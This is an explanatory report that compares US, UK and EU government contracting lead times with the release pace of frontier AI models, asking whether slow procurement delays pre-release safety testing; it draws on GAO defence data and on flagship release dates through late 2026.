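# Government contracting times and the release pace of frontier AI models

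## The periods being compared and the bodies that test models

Several governments now test frontier models before the public can use them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it comes out. Among other things, the testers check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, and how well its safeguards hold. Government staff do much of this work, but they have to get some of what they need from outside, including test questions, specialists' time, study participants and computing.

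A government contract often takes months to arrange, but a test before release may have to fit into days, and developers together put out a new frontier model every few weeks. An agency that began buying on the day it heard about a new model would usually receive the goods after that model's release, and possibly after several others. Yet the American testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. So it is unclear whether slow contracting holds testing back, and finding out requires care in choosing which days to count.

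### The three testing bodies

The American centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It took its present name in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies that September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order confused some agencies.

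NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the centre's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Under these agreements, CAISSI sees an unreleased model when the developer chooses to share it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers can see the model's underlying capabilities. The centre's place in government may be changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that the administration planned to bring three senior CAISSI officials into the White House.

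The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025 and has been building its testing team since November 2023. By the end of 2025 it had run two years of tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the areas tested as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people.

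The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act makes evaluations of frontier models mandatory (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*), whereas CAISSI's work with developers requires their consent.

### What testers do and what they may have to buy

A pre-release test combines several kinds of test. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which predates the 2025 change of name, is still a useful account of how they fit together. In the cheapest kind, which is automated, software puts a large set of questions to the model, and another language model grades the answers against marking schemes written by specialists. In agent tests, testers give the model tools and a job with many steps, such as finding a "flag" hidden somewhere on a target computer. In expert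 red-teaming, specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help from the model. A human uplift study measures how much the model improves people's performance. Some participants get the model, others get only existing tools such as internet search, and researchers compare how well the two groups do the same task.

UK AISI planned to arrange these tests in tiers, so that worrying results from quick tests would trigger slower ones. Automated tests were to take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. The middle tier, with hand-crafted attempts to bring out a model's abilities and some red-teaming, was to take one to two weeks. Full red-teaming, with an uplift study where necessary, could take several weeks. The institute described the tiers as an ideal it was working towards, so these figures are plans rather than measured durations.

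A testing body's own staff do much of the thinking. They decide which dangers to test for, design the experiments, build the software (UK AISI wrote its own testing framework, Inspect), try to get the best performance they can from the model, and check the results. Testing also requires other inputs that are harder to produce in-house.

DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI made with CAISSI. Experts compiled the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISSI worked with Scale under a cooperative research agreement rather than buying DualChem. Even so, 20 months passed between the announcement of the partnership in February 2025 and the publication of the questions in October 2026. That period also included choosing chemistry as the subject and trying the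 questions on about 30 models, so it overstates how long it takes to write 600 questions. Still, the example suggests that not every slow test can be blamed on procurement rules.

Red-teaming takes time from people with rare knowledge, and it has to be repeated for each model. Uplift studies need participants. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts about 16 such studies and found sample sizes from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The method is still being developed. CAISSI published draft guidance on it only on 24 November 2026, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and gave the public 90 days to comment.

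The last input is hosting, meaning the computers that run a model. When a developer grants early access, it can run the model on its own machines. For an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the underlying files for anyone to download, the tester has to find the hardware or pay a company that has it. CAISI has assessed several open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both from China.

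### The steps of a purchase

Suppose a testing body decides to buy a new set of chemistry questions from a company. The stages of such a purchase are clearest in American federal practice, and British and European purchases go through broadly similar ones.

1. Staff define the need and decide to meet it with a contract.
2. They plan the purchase. That means market research (who could write such questions, and at what price), a cost estimate, a statement of the work, the approvals and the money.
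3. The agency may give the public early warning. It can ask companies for information, circulate a draft of its terms, or post a presolicitation notice, which under the federal rules in Schwabe's *Part 5* (2025), a law firm's marked-up copy, announces that a solicitation will follow in the near future.
4. The agency issues the solicitation, the formal document that invites offers and sets out the requirement, the terms and the grounds for choosing a winner.
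5. Companies send in their bids.
6. Officials evaluate the bids on technical merit and price. They may negotiate and let bidders revise their offers.
7. The agency picks a winner, and a contracting officer signs the contract. This is the award.
8. If the award is a standing contract, the agency still has to place an order before work starts. A standing contract is an agreement signed in advance under which an agency can place orders without a new open competition. An order is a funded instruction to do specific work, and British buyers call it a call-off.
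9. The company finds its chemists, writes the questions and delivers them.

Procurement administrative lead time (PALT) is the time from the date an agency issues the initial solicitation (step 4) to the date of the award (step 7). *Reducing procurement administrative lead time using modern business practices* (Wooten, 2021) set this definition for the whole US government. PALT excludes steps 1 to 3 and delivery.

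Until 2024, the US Defense Department used a tool with twelve milestones for its largest purchases. Four of the milestones came before the solicitation, according to *Defense Contracts* (2024), an audit by GAO, Congress's watchdog. The government-wide contract database records only two of the twelve, the solicitation and the award, so it does not show how long the earlier planning took. In *Analysis of the 2021 Office of Federal Procurement Policy Definition*, Lowry and Droeske (2022) compared PALT, the time from solicitation to award, with the policies meant to speed up Air Force buying between 2015 and 2021. They found that PALT does not capture the effect of most of these policies, and recommended measuring the time before the solicitation separately.

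The rules for the starting date can also make a purchase look quicker than it felt to the people waiting for it. A draft solicitation does not start the clock. If an agency first asks for short outlines of research ideas and then invites full proposals from the best, the clock starts when the agency signs the invitation, so the weeks spent reading outlines are not counted. An order at prices that a standing contract already fixes, with nothing left to negotiate, has a PALT of zero by definition. Some offices also keep a longer count, from the day the contracting staff receive a complete purchase request, and Wooten encouraged them to continue. Two offices can therefore report quite different lead times for near-identical purchases.

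Small purchases may be missing from GAO's data because agencies have to report solicitation dates only above a threshold, generally $250,000 in the years GAO studied. GAO also left out basic ordering agreements and blanket purchase agreements, two looser kinds of advance arrangement, because the database has no solicitation dates for them.

Full lead time, from the first public notice of a need to the first funded order for work, is the more useful figure for someone waiting to run a test. Where a contract itself funds specific work, the award counts as that order. The measure works in Britain, the EU and the United States because it relies on dates that buyers publish. It leaves out private planning before the first notice and the work after the order.

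### The contract, the releases and the test

Award duration is how long a contract runs after the award, which officials also call its period of performance. Release interval is the number of days between consecutive frontier releases, and it depends heavily on which developers' releases are included. If four developers each release a model every twelve weeks, the interval is twelve weeks for any one of them but averages three weeks for the group.

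An access window runs from a tester's first access to an unreleased model to the model's public release. Active testing time is the part of that window in which the tester runs tests. It can be much shorter than the window, because staff may need days to connect the model and must leave time to report to the developer before release. An open-weight model has no access window if testers first get it on the day of its public release.

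An invented timeline shows all the periods together.

| Date | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Staff decide they need chemistry questions | None starts yet |
| 1 March | First public notice | Full lead time starts |
| 15 April | Solicitation | PALT starts |
| 14 July | Award of a one-year standing contract | PALT ends at 90 days; award duration of 365 days starts |
| 4 August | First funded order | Full lead time ends at 156 days |
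| 22 September | Another developer releases a frontier model | Release interval starts |
| 29 September | The company delivers the questions | 212 days after the first notice |
| 6 October | Testers get access to a new, unreleased model | Access window starts |
| 8–14 October | Testers run their tests | Active testing time of 7 days |
| 20 October | The developer releases the model | Access window ends at 14 days; release interval ends at 28 days |

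PALT is 90 days in this example, about a third of the 262 days between the staff's decision and the delivery. That is fairly quick for a new standing contract; the median in GAO's defence data was 179 days. If a frontier model came out every 28 days, seven or eight would appear between the first notice and the delivery.

### When a long lead time matters

A limit is a binding constraint if removing it, with everything else unchanged, would make testing earlier or more thorough. For example, a bakery might wait a month for each delivery of flour but have six weeks' supply in its storeroom and only one oven, which runs all day. The oven is the binding constraint, because a second oven would let the bakery make more bread and faster deliveries would not.

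Testing can work the same way. UK AISI described designing and reviewing its evaluations, and drafting the report, before it began connecting the model, so that staff could start at once. In the invented timeline, the 212 days did not delay the testers, because the questions arrived a week before the model. If the developer had opened the same two-week window on 1 September, the questions would have arrived two weeks after the release, and the slow purchase would have kept testers from using them before it.

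How much buying ahead can help depends on what the agency is buying. Question sets stay useful for a reasonably long time, though not forever, and Scale could run about 30 models through the same 600 questions. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that models learn from tests that circulate widely, which is why the company withheld the questions. An agency cannot stockpile an expert's time with a particular model, but it can use a standing contract to secure the right to call on the expert later. If the prices are already fixed, the order can be very quick.

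Uplift studies are difficult to schedule. An agency can recruit participants early, but their sessions require the model itself, which must not change during the study. Paskov and colleagues warn that developers may update a system partway through a study, so that early and late participants use different versions.

Standing contracts also expire. If a contract lasts one year and the full lead time is five months, an agency that wants no gap has to publish the first notice for the replacement about seven months into the current contract. Several limits can also apply at once. If the questions and the model would both arrive on the same day, speeding up only one of them saves no time, but speeding up both does. Staff time can also be a limit, because staff may have no free week to use either.

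Buying ahead helps least against a danger that nobody foresaw. If a new model has an ability that no existing test covers, and no standing contract is broad enough to pay for a new test, the agency has to start again at step 1 with the access window already open.

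## How long US agencies take to award contracts

An agency that starts a purchase from scratch may wait anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year for the award, depending mostly on the kind of award and its value. The most detailed figures come from GAO's 2024 audit, which covers only the Defense Department. Most military purchases are very different from what a testing body would buy, such as a set of chemistry questions, but the audit separates awards by size and kind, so we can pick out those that most resemble a testing body's purchases.

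### Defence awards from 2019 to 2022

GAO counted 235,158 new contracts and orders worth more than $250,000 from fiscal years 2019 through 2022 (October 2018 to September 2022). It calculated the PALT of each award from dates in the government-wide contract database. An award's value is the most the government could spend if it used every option, so a contract can count as large even if the agency ends up spending little.

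Over the four years, the median time for all awards fell from 41 days to 32. For awards under $50 million it fell from 36 days to 29, but for awards of $50 million or more it rose from 185 days to 255.

GAO chose medians because some recorded dates were wrong. Fewer than 2,000 awards showed a gap of five years or more between solicitation and award. GAO sent a sample of these to the organisations that had made the awards, which replied that all or most of the figures were mistaken or misleading. For some orders placed under a standing contract, officials had entered the contract's solicitation date.

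The median of 29 days mostly reflects orders under existing contracts, which made up 78% of the awards. The rest were either new standing contracts or definitive contracts, GAO's term for stand-alone contracts that allow no later orders. The medians for the three kinds differ widely.

| Kind of award | Under $50 million, 2019 | Under $50 million, 2022 | $50 million or more, 2019 | $50 million or more, 2022 |
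|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order under a standing contract | 22 days | 18 days | 109 days | 139 days |
| New stand-alone contract | 95 days | 93 days | 231 days | 245 days |
| New standing contract | 137 days | 130 days | 185 days | 300 days |
| All awards | 36 days | 29 days | 185 days | 255 days |

The time to award smaller orders fell by 18%, but the time to award new stand-alone contracts worth less than $50 million fell by only two days. Among large awards, award times rose most steeply for new standing contracts.

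Even the figures for orders understate the times most buyers would experience. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the armed forces, placed nearly a third of all the orders, many of them with the help of software. Almost 90% of its orders have the same date for solicitation and award. The orders with matching dates pull the defence-wide median for orders down to 21 days over the four years, compared with 49 days for the Army, 50 for the Navy and 38 for the Air Force.

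### What makes an award slower

Larger contracts take longer to award. For stand-alone contracts, the median time in GAO's data was 90 days below $10 million, 132 days from $10 million to $50 million, 213 days from $50 million to $250 million, and 322 days above that. For orders, the median rose from 18 days below $10 million to about 130 days for the two largest groups.

In the defence figures as a whole, competed awards were slightly quicker than uncompeted ones by 2022, even though competition gives officials more bids to read. The median for competed awards had fallen from 42 days to 31, while the median for uncompeted awards stayed at about 35. The mix of awards probably explains this. An order counts as competed if the agency gave several holders of a standing contract a fair chance at it, and such an order may take much less time than a new contract with a single company. Among new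 standing contracts of $50 million or more, competed awards took a median of 308 days in 2022 and uncompeted ones 235. But in 2019 the uncompeted ones had been slower, at 292 days against 185, so it's hard to infer a consistent effect from these figures.

The type of contract makes a larger difference. Under a fixed-price contract, the company bears the risk of going over budget, while under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the company's allowable costs up to a ceiling. Among stand-alone contracts, the median time was 77 days for fixed-price contracts and 209 days for cost-reimbursement contracts. Part of that gap has other causes. Cost-reimbursement contracts were larger on average ($24.1 million against $14.2 million), and many fixed-price contracts use the streamlined procedures for commercial products, where the rules forbid cost reimbursement. Agencies also tend to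 choose cost reimbursement when they cannot define the work well enough for companies to price it. A testing body that wants a new kind of test for a danger it only partly understands could easily be in that position.

Award times also vary with how an agency classifies the work. The median for contracts and orders combined was 25 days for information technology, 45 days for professional services and 137 days for research and development. For research and development, it was 247 days in the Army and 102 days in the Navy. New test questions could plausibly be classified as either professional services or research and development.

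### Why offices plan for longer

Contracting offices often publish tables of the time their internal customers should allow. MCIWEST's *Procurement Administrative Lead Time* is such a table, for commercial purchases by Marine Corps Installations West, which runs Marine bases in the western United States. It lists 150 days for services worth $50,000 to $7 million and 120 days for supplies worth $250,000 to $7 million. (The table is slightly untidy: services worth $50,000 to $250,000 also fall in a row that lists 30 days.)

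The 150-day figure is about five times the 29-day median for defence awards under $50 million. About half of the gap comes from comparing new contracts with orders, since the 2022 median for new stand-alone contracts under $50 million was 93 days.

MCIWEST also uses the longer count, from the day the contracting office accepts a ready request. The Army does much the same, according to Funk's *Procurement Lead Times* (2023). In 2018, the Pentagon asked for comments on the definition of PALT, and four of the six responses disagreed with its later starting date.

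PALT, the official measure, can leave out much of the time it takes to award a contract, as figures from the Navy's aircraft division show. *Acquistion Process from Requirement Identification to Contract Award* (Guarnero, 2024) gives the division's average times for competed service contracts under the full negotiation procedure, historically its slowest kind of purchase. In fiscal 2023, the average was 224 days from solicitation to award, but 453 days from the planning conference, a meeting held well before the solicitation. Five years earlier, the averages were 234 and 677 days. The division cut the longer process by more than 200 days, but about 95% of that reduction came before the solicitation, in the period PALT does not cover.

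Guarnero also set out a typical schedule for such a purchase, in which staff need 260 days to get from identifying the need to issuing the solicitation. That includes 80 days to prepare the request, 60 days for a draft solicitation and companies' questions about it, and 30 days to get the plan and formal findings approved. After the bids arrive, the award takes another 142 days, or 220 if the office negotiates. Guarnero put the totals at 402 and 480 days, but these leave out the time companies spend writing their bids. Before the 2025 rewrite of the federal rules, companies had at least 30 days to respond to most larger non-commercial solicitations, according to *Synopsis*, a Defense Acquisition University training handout. With those 30 days, the whole process would take at least 432 days, or 510 with negotiation.

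The rest of the gap is a safety margin. An office that promised the median time would miss its date on half its awards, and some awards take much longer. In *Acquisition Agility in Foreign Military Sales*, Hill, Kautz and Wilcox (2026) examined 32 US-funded defence service awards from fiscal 2019 to 2025. The median time from solicitation to award was 47 days, but the mean was 95 and the slowest award took 565. They chose these awards to match purchases for foreign governments, and half were worth $10 million or more, so the median is a poor guide to service contracts in general, and the spread is more useful for setting a deadline.

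### Statistical studies of lead time

Comparing median award times cannot separate causes that tend to occur together. A $100 million contract, for example, may also attract more bids and need a more elaborate evaluation. Several studies from the Naval Postgraduate School, or presented at its research symposium, have tried to separate such causes.

*Analyzing the Effects of Source Selection Method, Acquisition Type, and Service Component* (Landale and Rendon, 2016) examined 139 contracts from seven Air Force and Navy offices, using data that graduate students copied by hand from contract files. The mean time from identifying the need to the award was 303 days. It was 143 days when agencies took the cheapest bid that met their standards and 434 days when they weighed quality against price, which requires more judgement. The contracts in the second group were also worth over six times as much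 on average, and officials judged them on more factors. Once Landale and Rendon allowed for contract value, the number of evaluation factors and the number of bids, the method of choosing the winner no longer mattered, although many contracting staff believed that it drove the delay.

A 2017 study of 124 contracts by Landale, Rendon and Hawkins did find a weak effect of the method, with trade-offs taking about 36% longer, so the question is not quite settled. *How Long Does It Take to Award a Government Contract?* (Gill and Hawkins, 2021) reports that the study also linked each extra evaluation factor to a 28% longer lead time, and 10% more bids to a 1.9% longer one. Taken at face value, these figures imply that going from two factors to four would lengthen a 100-day purchase to 164 days, while a few more bids would make little difference. That probably overstates how much time an agency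 could save by dropping factors, since complicated purchases need more of them and may be slow for other reasons.

Gill and Hawkins took a random sample of 50,000 government-wide awards from fiscal 2020. To predict lead times from eleven facts about each award, they used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The useful predictors included the days left in the fiscal year, the value, the number of bids, the industry, the type of contract and the procedure used to invite bids. The time of year probably matters because much of an agency's money lapses if it is not committed by 30 September. The model explained 92% of the variation in lead times, but its mean squared error corresponds to an error of about 57 days, roughly twice the 28-day release interval in the invented timeline above.

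Gill and Hawkins made more accurate predictions for 2,960 awards by the Internal Revenue Service, counting from the approval of the purchase request. The predictions came within 30 days of the true date for 87% of awards and within a week for 44%. One of the three strongest predictors was the number of purchases the contracting specialist was already handling. A testing body can therefore wait for a contract because its buyers are busy, even when the rules would allow a quick award. They recommended spreading the work more evenly and covering as many needs as possible with existing standing contracts.

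Two weaknesses in their data are that fiscal 2020 included the first months of the pandemic and that the awards they had to leave out, for lack of a recorded solicitation date, may differ from the rest. Older results are also mixed. A 1992 regression on 559 awards at the Navy's China Lake site, also summarised by Gill and Hawkins, linked cost reimbursement and research work with shorter lead times, the opposite of the pattern in the recent defence medians. This may be partly because the study predates the 1990s laws that simplified commercial buying. Manuel, Chung and Feldman (2018) modelled Air Force awards of more than $500 million made without competition and found that price had no effect, but they had only 26 awards.

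### Civilian agencies and NIST

Civilian offices publish goals in a similar range to the Marine Corps. The Interior Business Center, part of the Interior Department, aims to award competitive contracts worth $150,000 to $10 million in 90 to 180 days. The goal without competition is 90 to 150 days, at most a month less. Competitive orders of up to $10 million under the centre's own standing contracts should take 45 to 120 days, and orders for services under government-wide standing contracts should take 60 to 180 days.

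The National Institutes of Health aims for faster awards. *How long does it take to award a contract?*, from its technology-buying office, NITAAC, lists up to 90 days for typical competitive purchases made on behalf of other agencies and up to 30 days for single-source purchases.

Both offices start counting when they receive a complete package. For the Interior Business Center, that means approved funding, a cost estimate, a full description of the work and the market research. These goals exclude the time spent writing the description, which may be the slow part for an agency that has never bought a model test.

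NIST does not appear to publish a lead time for its own purchases. Its parent, the Department of Commerce, included an appendix of planning lead times in *Acquisition Planning* (2011), a chapter of its acquisition manual. NOAA, the department's weather and oceans agency, attached a December 2015 edition of the chapter to its planning memo for fiscal 2018. Planning lead times would not show how quickly NIST's buyers work, but the contract database holds solicitation dates for civilian purchases above the reporting threshold, so a NIST median could be calculated in the same way as the defence ones. NIST may not match the defence median, because lead times differ a good deal between civilian agencies. Gill and Hawkins found some of the shortest at the Small Business Administration and the departments of Labor, the Treasury and Agriculture.

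### Attempts to speed up buying

The White House memo that set the official definition in January 2021 also suggested 16 ways to save time, 13 of which apply after the solicitation. For example, companies might send a video instead of part of a written bid, or demonstrate their product to the evaluators. The Pentagon added similar advice to its procedures in August 2022. It's hard to credit this advice with the fall in the defence medians, because the Pentagon issued its version only weeks before GAO's data end, and the wait for new contracts under $50 million hardly changed.

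GAO also found that the Pentagon's central contracting office did not regularly monitor lead times across the department, and so had overlooked the growing delays in large awards. According to GAO, the department agreed in May 2024 to review lead times every quarter by contract value and type. This should make delays easier to notice, but only those that occur after the solicitation.

In 2025 the government rewrote the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases. Schwabe's copy of the August 2025 text on public notices keeps the presolicitation notice. Under the old rules, a larger non-commercial purchase needed at least 15 days between that notice and the solicitation, and then at least 30 days for bids. Even if an agency could skip both waits, it would save 45 days, and only 30 of those would count toward PALT, which starts at the solicitation.

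The defence medians stop in September 2022, so they cannot show the rewrite's effects. Hill and colleagues' sample runs to fiscal 2025, but it has only three US-funded service awards from that year. The older medians are therefore best read as a baseline from before the new rules.

The White House has also pushed agencies towards commercial products and services. According to GovWin IQ's *OMB Pressures Agencies Away from Custom Solutions Toward Commercial Offerings*, a 2026 memo responded to a finding that more than two-thirds of federal contract spending in fiscal 2024 went to non-commercial purchases. Over $130 billion of that paid for common services such as professional support and information technology. Agencies can use streamlined procedures for commercial purchases, so the policy could shorten some purchases for model testing. It fits rented computing well, since that is an ordinary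 commercial service, but fits less easily with a custom, confidential set of questions about chemical weapons.

### The range for a purchase of $0.3 million to $5 million

Most model-testing purchases are worth about $0.3 million to $5 million. The closest defence medians cover awards of $250,000 to $10 million, except the median for new standing contracts, which covers all those under $50 million.

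| Route | Defence median, from solicitation | Planning figures, from a complete request |
|---|---|---|
| Order under an existing standing contract | 18 days (35 to 48 in the Army, Navy and Air Force) | 45 to 120 days if competed (Interior Business Center) |
| New stand-alone contract | 90 days (64 to 117 in the Army, Navy and Air Force) | 90 to 180 days if competed (Interior Business Center); 150 days for services (MCIWEST) |
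| New standing contract | 130 days in 2022 | 90 to 180 days if competed (Interior Business Center) |

A new competitive contract of this size will probably take three to six months from a complete request to the award. An agency that treats the work as research should plan for the upper end of that range. An order under an existing standing contract will more often take one to four months, though it can take as little as a day if prices are already fixed.

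Preparing the request takes additional time. The 260 days in the Navy's schedule are probably too many for a $1 million set of questions, since that schedule describes the office's most demanding competitions, but preparation could still take as long as the award itself. With a new standing contract, the first order also adds to the wait. At the defence medians, the contract and first order together take about five or six months from the solicitation.

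## How often frontier models are released

From April 2025 to early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together released 23 flagship models, one every 26 days on average. Individually, OpenAI's median gap between flagships was 56 days and Anthropic's was about 72, while Google once went almost eight months without a new one. Other published counts go as high as one release every four days, mostly because people disagree about which models to count.

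### Flagship releases since April 2025

The table below lists the models that were in their developer's top line of general-purpose models and that any paying customer could use. Anthropic's top line was Opus until June 2026 and Fable after that. Google's was Pro, followed by Argon and Carbon in the Gemini 4 series.

This rule leaves out smaller and cheaper versions, "Pro" versions that use more computing on each answer, and models for a single field, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. It also leaves out models available only to selected customers and updates that keep the old name. A "preview" counts if it was on general sale. Google, for example, still labelled Gemini 3 Pro a preview when it shut the model down in March 2026.

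Most of the Anthropic dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). The Google dates come from Google's (2026) changelog for software developers and from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), which also give the date for Claude Fable 5.2. The dates for OpenAI's models up to July 2026 and for Claude Opus 4 come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The date for GPT-6 Astra comes from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

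The last column is the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale.

| Date | Developer | Model | Days since its previous flagship | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | – | 147.1 |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | – | 143.0 |
| 5 August 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 75 | 144.4 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 113 | 150.0 |
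| 13 November 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 98 | 149.6 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 232 | 153.1 |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 111 | 150.0 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 28 | 153.3 |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 | 155.0 |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 56 | 156.2 |
| 19 February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 | 154.6 |
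| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 28 | 156.5 |
| 16 April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 155.9 |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 49 | 158.7 |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 | 157.7 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 162.5 |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 77 | 161.1 |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 84 | – |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 169 |
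| 13 October 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 236 | – |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69 | 174 |
| 10 November 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 | – |
| By 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | at most 75 | about 174 |

Two of the OpenAI entries are less certain than the rest. The table includes GPT-5.3 Codex, though it was a coding model by name, because it was also the strongest model OpenAI had released. The release date of GPT-6.2 Astra is unclear. Epoch had tested it by 17 November, when it published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), so the calculations below use that day. The scores of 169 and 174 come from Epoch's newsletter of 11 November.

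This section lists open-weight models separately because testers may get no early access to them. These were the main open-weight releases from February to June 2026, with dates and scores from Epoch.

| Date | Model | Developer | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | GLM-5 | Z.ai | 146.2 |
| 12 February | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 146.8 |
| 16 February | Qwen 3.5 (397B-A17B) | Alibaba | 147.2 |
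| 2 April | Gemma 4 31B | Google | 142.4 |
| 7 April | GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 150.9 |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 151.0 |
| 24 April | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 149.2 |
| 4 June | Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | 143.1 |
| 16 June | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 152.0 |

That is about one every 16 days. GLM-5.2, the strongest of them, scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which was seven months older.

### Median intervals

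Each interval below is counted in the half-year of the later release. For example, Anthropic released four flagships in the first half of 2026. Opus 4.6 came 73 days after Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 came 70 days later, Opus 4.8 came 42 days after that, and Fable 5 followed 12 days later. The median interval is 56 days, the average of the middle two values, 42 and 70.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 | July to 5 December 2026 |
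|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, median | 98 days | 49 days | 75 days |
| Anthropic, median | 93 days | 56 days | 76.5 days |
| Google, median | 232 days | 93 days | 132 days |
| All three together, median | 11.5 days | 14 days | 27 days |
| All three together, mean | 34 days | 22.5 days | 23 days |

Google's first figure counts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Epoch dates to 31 March 2025, just before the main table starts. The second quarter of 2025 has only one interval, the 36 days between o3 and Opus 4.

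The combined median interval more than doubled over the period while the combined mean fell by a third, because releases come in clusters. In November 2025 all three developers released a flagship within 11 days. A cluster like that makes most of the intervals very short, even if no models came out in the months around it. The median shows how soon the next model tends to follow, and the mean shows how many models a tester must handle in a year. The mean is more useful for planning staff time, though a tester with a small team may care more about the clusters.

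OpenAI and Anthropic both released flagship models much faster in early 2026 and then slowed down. This pattern could easily be chance, since each cell in the table covers only two to four intervals, but the table does not support the idea that flagship releases keep getting faster.

### Why published counts disagree

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 67 flagship releases by seven developers from March 2023 to mid-July 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026, which suggests a steady acceleration.

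The 8-day figure is much lower than the 22.5-day mean above, partly because Segreto added xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot to the three developers in the table. Including more developers shortens the combined gap between releases even if none of them speeds up. Segreto called this a composition effect and noted that adding four more companies would shrink the gaps again.

The other reason is a broader definition of a flagship model. Segreto put the average gap between Anthropic's launches in 2026 at 29 days. The average calculated from Anthropic's release notes is also 29 days if Sonnet, its mid-priced line, is included. On that count, there were six launches from 5 February to 30 June, with five gaps totalling 145 days. Without the Sonnet models, the average for the first half of 2026 is 49 days.

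Leaving out point releases gives a far lower count. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) did so to avoid rewarding companies for inflating their version numbers, and counted 13 major releases by Anthropic, 11 by OpenAI and 8 by Google from early 2023 to June 2026.

Trackers that list nearly every language model are at the other extreme. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) uses data that an automated research tool took from one of them. That tracker lists 84 releases by ten developers in 2025, or one every 4.3 days, compared with 24 in Segreto's count. It has 63 entries for OpenAI alone since 2018. One launch can produce several entries. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, and Epoch scores each separately.

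Whether a developer is at the frontier is also a matter of judgement. Segreto and SwiftAlerts both judged that Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025. But Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark, from 8 April 2026, with a score of 152.6. That was about six points below the record at the time and roughly level with the best open-weight models of that spring.

Even the date of a release can be uncertain when access widens in stages. Anthropic gave a few organisations Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a version of similar strength for the public. This was less than three months after it had called the model too disruptive for existing safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June and restored it on 1 July.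 April, June and July are all defensible release dates, but the table uses 9 June, the first day ordinary customers could pay for the model.

### Frequent releases and large steps

A short interval between releases is a poor guide to how much the new model can do. Opus 4.7 came 70 days after Opus 4.6 and scored about one point higher on Epoch's index, while Fable 5 came 12 days after Opus 4.8 and scored almost five points higher.

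Epoch fits a straight line through the models that set a new record on the index when they came out. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. Epoch counts ten record-setters from o3 in April 2025 to Fable 5 in June 2026, released 47 days apart on average. Five of the ten are "Pro" versions that the table leaves out.

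Most of these records were small gains over the previous one. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for GPT-5 Pro to 3.2 points for GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's 90% range for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, so the index can't reliably distinguish one record-setter from the next. It measures change over several months better. At 14 points a year, a five-point rise takes about 130 days, and the record rose by that much from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.2 Pro that December.

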